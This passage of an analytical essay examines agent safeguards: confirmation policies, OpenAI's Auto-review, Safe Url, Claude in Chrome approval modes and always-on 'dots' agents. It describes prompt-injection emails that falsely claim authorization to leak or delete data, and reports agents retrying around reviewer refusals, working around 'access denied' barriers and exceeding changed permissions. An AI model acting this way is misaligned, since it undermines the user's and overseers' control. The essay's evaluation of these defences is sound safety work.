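Those instructions can come from OpenAI or from a developer who builds a product on the model. OpenAI sets a platform policy for high-risk actions, and the developer can add rules about when the product should ask for confirmation. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize its own instructions over the developer's, so a developer presumably can't switch off the rules for high-risk actions.

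OpenAI says this design lets it correct a bad rule quickly and lets developers adapt the questions to their product. The design would also let users, whom the policy was meant to protect, set their own policy, for example to make the agent stricter in some areas. OpenAI did not launch that option, so only OpenAI and developers could change the policy.

OpenAI also rewrote its test of confirmation recall and ran it on three models:

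| What the agent should ask about | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| High-stakes communications | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| General confirmation | 94% | 91% | 94% |

These scores aren't comparable with ChatGPT agent's 91% from July 2025 because the test is new. GPT-5.4 scored the same as GPT-5.2 in every row, so moving the policy into the instructions doesn't seem to have changed how often the agent asks for confirmation when it should. In the last row, the agent still missed about one confirmation in 17.

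OpenAI had published no figure for needless confirmations with Operator or ChatGPT agent, but by 2026 it was counting them. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it took recent conversations with an older model, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used automatic labels to look for several kinds of deceptive behaviour, including "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". OpenAI doesn't explain in the card why a needless question counts as deception. The conversations came from general use of ChatGPT, so the check is weak evidence of how often a shopping agent interrupts its user for no reason.

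### A question about the data itself

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), a post from the same month, explains that the company didn't want to depend on recognising attacks because the most effective ones had come to resemble social engineering, or fooling a person with a plausible story. In an example that outside researchers had reported in 2025, an email about a company restructuring claimed that the reader's AI assistant had "full authorization" to process employee profiles, and told it to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. The attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails. Like the "mailbox hygiene" email in Anthropic's tests, this email claimed an approval that the user had never given.

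To recognise such an email, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to fool the worker sometimes, so separate software limits how much the worker can refund.

ChatGPT's counterpart to the refund limit is a check called Safe Url. It looks for cases where the agent is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. When it finds one, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks her to confirm, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to try another way. The check also covers pages the agent opens in Atlas.

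This kind of confirmation should work better than the usual kind because software triggers it after detecting something specific, as with a browser's malware warning, and the user sees the data itself. An ordinary confirmation might show her only the agent's description. She still has to judge whether the recipient should have the data, which is easy if the website is a stranger's but hard if it looks like her employer's. OpenAI says the model refuses most of these attacks before the check is needed, so users should rarely see the question. The post gives no figures for what Safe Url misses or how people answer.

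### A separate agent answers instead of the user

In April 2026, OpenAI began letting software answer some approval requests in place of the user. It started with Codex, its agent for programmers, which normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files and change some of them. Codex previously needed the user's approval to go outside the sandbox, for example to reach the internet, unless it ran in Full Access mode, which removed the sandbox.

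*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) argues that frequent approval requests made people less safe. Some users switched to Full Access. Others approved commands they didn't understand, or wrote rules that approved whole classes of command in advance. Within OpenAI, a sizable minority had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program.

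Auto-review sends the request to a second agent. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Auto-review*, this reviewer sees a shortened record of the session and the exact action the first agent proposes. The record usually includes the user's messages and the results of earlier steps, but not the first agent's private reasoning. If the reviewer approves, the action goes ahead. If it refuses, it gives a reason, and the first agent must find a materially safer method or stop and ask the user.

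Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The other 720 would all have interrupted the user in the old mode. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue in 4 of the 7 refused cases and asked the user in the other 3.

OpenAI's researchers also tested whether the reviewer stops dangerous actions, using artificial examples because real ones were rare. It refused 90.3% of overeager actions by the agent, such as irreversible operations or data transfers that the user hadn't intended. It refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the test also included attacks that deleted or altered data, the figure fell to 90.2%. OpenAI explained that most of the attacks the reviewer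 missed weren't very serious, and that its researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

The measure of false alarms is harder to interpret. On a sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%, which OpenAI treats as a sign that it rarely raises false alarms. But OpenAI also argues in the post that people approve commands without understanding them. Without examining the remaining 0.9%, we can't tell whether they include dangerous actions that the employees should have refused.

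Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI doesn't expect a system of this kind ever to give firm guarantees. The record the reviewer reads can include text from a poisoned page. Google's critic in Chrome is less exposed to such text, but it has less evidence for judging whether an action is right.

Auto-review depends on a boundary that software can enforce. A programmer's command either stays inside the sandbox or doesn't, so the agent doesn't have to recognise that its action is risky. Shopping has no such clear boundary. The triggers OpenAI listed in May 2026 include opening a new website, but not clicking "Place order" on a site the agent may already use. That click would depend on the confirmation policy. The user also still decided whether the agent could operate an app on their computer.

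### When the reviewer refuses

When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It interrupts the work after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can try to overrule a refusal by approving that exact action for one more attempt. The reviewer takes this approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

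OpenAI later tested how agents respond to a refusal. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around Auto-review in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never tried to.

Astra complied less often when the obstacle came from the environment, such as an "access denied" error. It looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI notes that most of these situations were low-stakes, but a website's barrier may be an ordinary user's only sign that the agent is somewhere it shouldn't be.

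### What Claude in Chrome still asks

Anthropic lets users of Claude in Chrome choose between human and automated review. Its permissions guide listed three modes in August 2026.

In "Manually approve", Claude follows a plan that the user has approved and still asks before sensitive steps. "Automatically approve" checks every action for problems such as data theft and prompt injection. If an action seems unsafe, Claude blocks it, then looks for another way or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about each step. "Skip all approvals" turns off both the questions and the checks.

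During the August 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave three examples of high-risk actions that Claude would ask about. The rules have since diverged:

| Action | August 2025 pilot, default mode | 2026, "Automatically approve" |
|---|---|---|
| Making a purchase | The user confirms | Anthropic prohibits it |
| Publishing something | The user confirms | Automated review, with a question to the user when needed |
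| Sharing personal data | The user confirms | The user confirms before Claude enters potentially sensitive information on a website |

The user's role has therefore shrunk for two reasons. Anthropic trusts an automated check to handle most cases of publishing, and it doesn't rely on the user's approval at all for purchases.

The prohibitions also cover creating accounts, trading investments and permanently deleting emails or files. If the ban on permanent deletion holds under attack, the email that persuaded Claude to delete a user's messages in 2025 should now fail, even if the user would have approved the deletion. Anthropic doesn't explain in the guide whether it enforces these prohibitions with separate software or relies on the model to follow them.

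The guide is also inconsistent about the third mode, in which the user chooses to skip all approvals. It says that Claude won't pause to ask in this mode, but later lists actions that need explicit permission in every mode, including granting authorisations and entering sensitive information. A user may therefore think she has more or less protection than she does, depending on which passage she relies on.

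Anthropic advises users to watch the agent closely in automatic mode, or return to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. This is sensible, but a user who chose automatic mode to save time has to remember to switch back.

Anthropic says outside security experts tried to get dangerous actions past the automatic check, but its guide doesn't include their success rate. Anthropic also reports that fewer than 0.08% of attacks succeeded, far below the pilot's 11.2%, but the two figures come from different tests. The 0.08% figure covers all of the extension's safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much of the protection comes from the reviewer and how much from the user.

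### What GPT-6 Astra's figures leave out

OpenAI has published more about what each safeguard adds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that introduced the model in September 2026, reports how often agents caused unintended outcomes on an internal set of computer tasks chosen to provoke them:

| Safeguards in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Neither Auto-review nor the confirmation policy | 22.0% | 2.4% |
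| With Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% |

Anthropic's models scored between 9.5% and 18.3% without these safeguards, although OpenAI ran that comparison itself. OpenAI says its own users never encounter the set-up in the first row.

The largest improvement came from the change of model, since Astra with no reviewer did better than Sol with one. Auto-review removed about four fifths of Sol's bad outcomes but only a quarter of Astra's, possibly because Astra no longer makes the obvious mistakes and its remaining ones look acceptable to the reviewer too. Astra's drop from 2.4% to 1.8% may also be partly chance, which is hard to judge because the post doesn't give the number of tasks.

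The user's contribution is missing from these figures. The first row excludes the confirmation policy, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the second row includes it. The system card comes closer, because it reports a similar test with and without the policy, which OpenAI gives to the agent by default:

| Unintended outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
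|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

These figures are from the launch. Later that month, OpenAI added results for updated versions of some of its alignment tests. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and resources that were easy to confuse, so ordinary users should see lower rates.

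The policy reduced Sol's bad outcomes by 57% and Astra's by about 12%. In January 2025, OpenAI had said that Operator's confirmations reduced risk by about 90%. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the newer result suggests that the 90% figure was optimistic for difficult tasks. The policy helped most with transactions, where there is an obvious moment to ask. It helped less with data, perhaps because an agent can leak information in a step that doesn't seem to need approval.

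Even these numbers probably overstate how much protection users provide. OpenAI doesn't say who answered when an agent asked for approval. If a run counted as safe because the agent had paused, the test assumed a user who stops every harmful action, or d = 1. If the whole improvement came from questions and real users stop half of the harmful actions they are asked about, Sol's rate with the policy would be 13.4%, not 8.0%, and Astra's would be 3.2%. The policy may also have made the agents more careful without making them ask, in which case less depends on the user.

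OpenAI clarified what Astra should do when the user doesn't reply, which had been unclear with ChatGPT agent. In Codex, Astra can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If no answer comes, it makes a sensible assumption on minor matters but waits on consequential decisions. This is the right distinction, though the agent still has to recognise which decisions are consequential.

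Another automated system now monitors Astra for unauthorised behaviour and can stop it. OpenAI says that if the system pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the agent continues. The user may therefore still have to decide whether the system raised a false alarm.

### Dots: agents that work between conversations

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. Each has its own computer and browser in the cloud and can work on a goal for a long time without a new request. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the user connects the apps a dot needs and sets what it can do on its own.

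That is a form of the user customisation OpenAI had withheld in March. It could suit people who know which decisions they want to make themselves. But in Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules were less protected than those who answered every request. Whether dots avoid this problem depends on how users write the rules and answer the remaining questions, and OpenAI has published no study of either.

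OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots. OpenAI's appendix on dots doesn't list the actions that need approval, but it describes how testing changed the policy. Testers posed as colleagues or online services to try to extract private data, and found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation. OpenAI revised the policy, and in the scenarios it retested, the changes worked even when the user had told the dot never to ask permission. So users can delegate a lot, but OpenAI intends dots to keep asking for some confirmations even when told not to.

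In automated attack tests, OpenAI ran 100 trials in which a dot received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks, and found no successful attack. In the trials that OpenAI inspected, dots commonly withheld the risky action and notified or asked the user. If each trial is one independent test, 0 successful attacks in 100 trials is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. In a second test, the attacker kept improving a single email and had no success in 2,638 valid attempts.

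Dots did worse at keeping track of what they were allowed to do. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without anyone telling them, so they had to work out the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI flagged moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe. People use an always-on agent for one errand after another, and the result suggests that dots become less reliable at judging what they may do as the errands accumulate. When the environment explicitly revoked or changed a permission, dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases.

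### What a reviewer catches and what it can't know

OpenAI also adapted Auto-review to dots, with instructions that cover spending money and sending messages as well as deleting files. To test the reviewer, OpenAI created 30 disallowed actions in each of six categories by editing records of its employees' dots, for example by removing the sentence in which the user had allowed something. The reviewer generally did well, but it was slightly weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action.

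In the formula e × (1 − r × d), an automated reviewer takes the user's place in d. Suppose that it stops 90.3% of the dangerous actions that reach it, as in OpenAI's test of overeager actions. Human reviewers could be as poor as Anthropic's professional testers or as good as Yan's first group of lay users. If humans and software make their mistakes independently, the combinations look like this:

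| Who reviews the action | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|
| A person similar to Anthropic's testers | 13.6% |
| A person similar to Yan's lay users | 60% |
| The automated reviewer | 90.3% |
| The automated reviewer, then a person similar to Anthropic's testers | 91.6% |
| The automated reviewer, then a person similar to Yan's lay users | 96.1% |

The numbers come from three different tests, so they are only a rough guide. They strongly support letting software answer a long series of technical requests, because asking the programmer again would add 1.3 percentage points of protection and bring back hundreds of interruptions. The case for keeping the user is much better when there are a few requests in plain language, because she would stop more than half of what the reviewer had let through.

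Software also doesn't tire, and can apply the same policy to the thousandth action as to the first. That consistency can help attackers, because OpenAI publishes Auto-review's code and default policy, and an attacker can test attempts on a private copy until one works. The limit on repeated refusals doesn't apply to those tests. Publishing the policy also lets outside researchers find its weaknesses, and may well be worth the risk.

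The weakest part of the table is its assumption that the agent and the reviewer make mistakes independently. At launch, Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is closely related to the models it was checking, and it reads much of the same material as the agent. If 5 in 100 orders are wrong and the reviewer normally catches 90% of errors, an average of 0.5 errors get through. But suppose 2 of the 5 are wrong because the checkout page hides a fee, as may have happened with Fowler's eggs, and the reviewer relies on the agent's incomplete record of that page. It misses both, plus an average of 0.3 of the other 3, so 2.3 errors get through. A user who looks at the shop's own page could still notice the fee if it is visible at that point.

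More capable reviewers may make fewer of these mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models were better at detecting risk and inferring what the user intended. But a reviewer can infer her intentions only from what she has said or done, so it has no basis for predicting that she would be embarrassed if her sister received a politely worded email. Software could ask her about such things, but that would mean interrupting her again.

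### Purchases and permissions at the end of 2026

OpenAI still requires the user's approval for purchases and has made it stricter. On 13 November 2026, it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay with the user's card without ever receiving the card details. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that each purchase needs a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. Users can review the items and the total first, according to Financial Express' *What is ChatGPT Wallet, and how to set it up*.

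If the payment system enforces the check, a misled dot can't pay through the wallet without asking the user. This should bring confirmation recall for wallet purchases close to 100% without relying on the model. But the dot might be able to pay without the new check at a shop where the user has saved a card, as Fowler had at Instacart. Only the confirmation policy and the automated reviewer could then prevent an unapproved purchase.

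A fingerprint proves that the right person approved the payment, but not that she read the total. Engadget notes that the approval also creates a record that may help settle disputes. If that record contained only the user's fingerprint, it would mostly help the other side. It would help her most if it included the item and price she saw, since she could then show that the shop charged her for something else.

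The wallet started with Pro subscribers in the United States. Financial Express reports that OpenAI plans to let users set spending limits and approve certain purchases in advance. Google's agent already allowed this. The strict check at checkout may therefore be temporary.

On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan and to Europe. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a dot had become "less likely to ask for permission you've already given", while still checking before important actions. Fewer repeated questions would be welcome, but deciding what an earlier permission covers is difficult. A user who let her dot email the landlord about a leaking tap hasn't necessarily agreed to an email about moving out. The test with a series of tasks suggests that dots can misjudge such limits.

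Dots can also suggest actions that the user never requested, which gives her less to check them against. Digiday's *OpenAI hasn't ruled out ads in 'dots', its always-on AI assistant* describes an OpenAI employee's dot that suggests a family outing every Sunday without being asked. Users can see what a dot is doing in an activity view and stop or redirect it. But when a lay user could catch an error, such as the wrong shoes or an unexpected resignation letter, it was mostly by comparing the proposed action with her request. If a dot proposes zoo tickets unprompted, she can refuse because she doesn't want to go, but she has no request to compare with the date, price or number of tickets.
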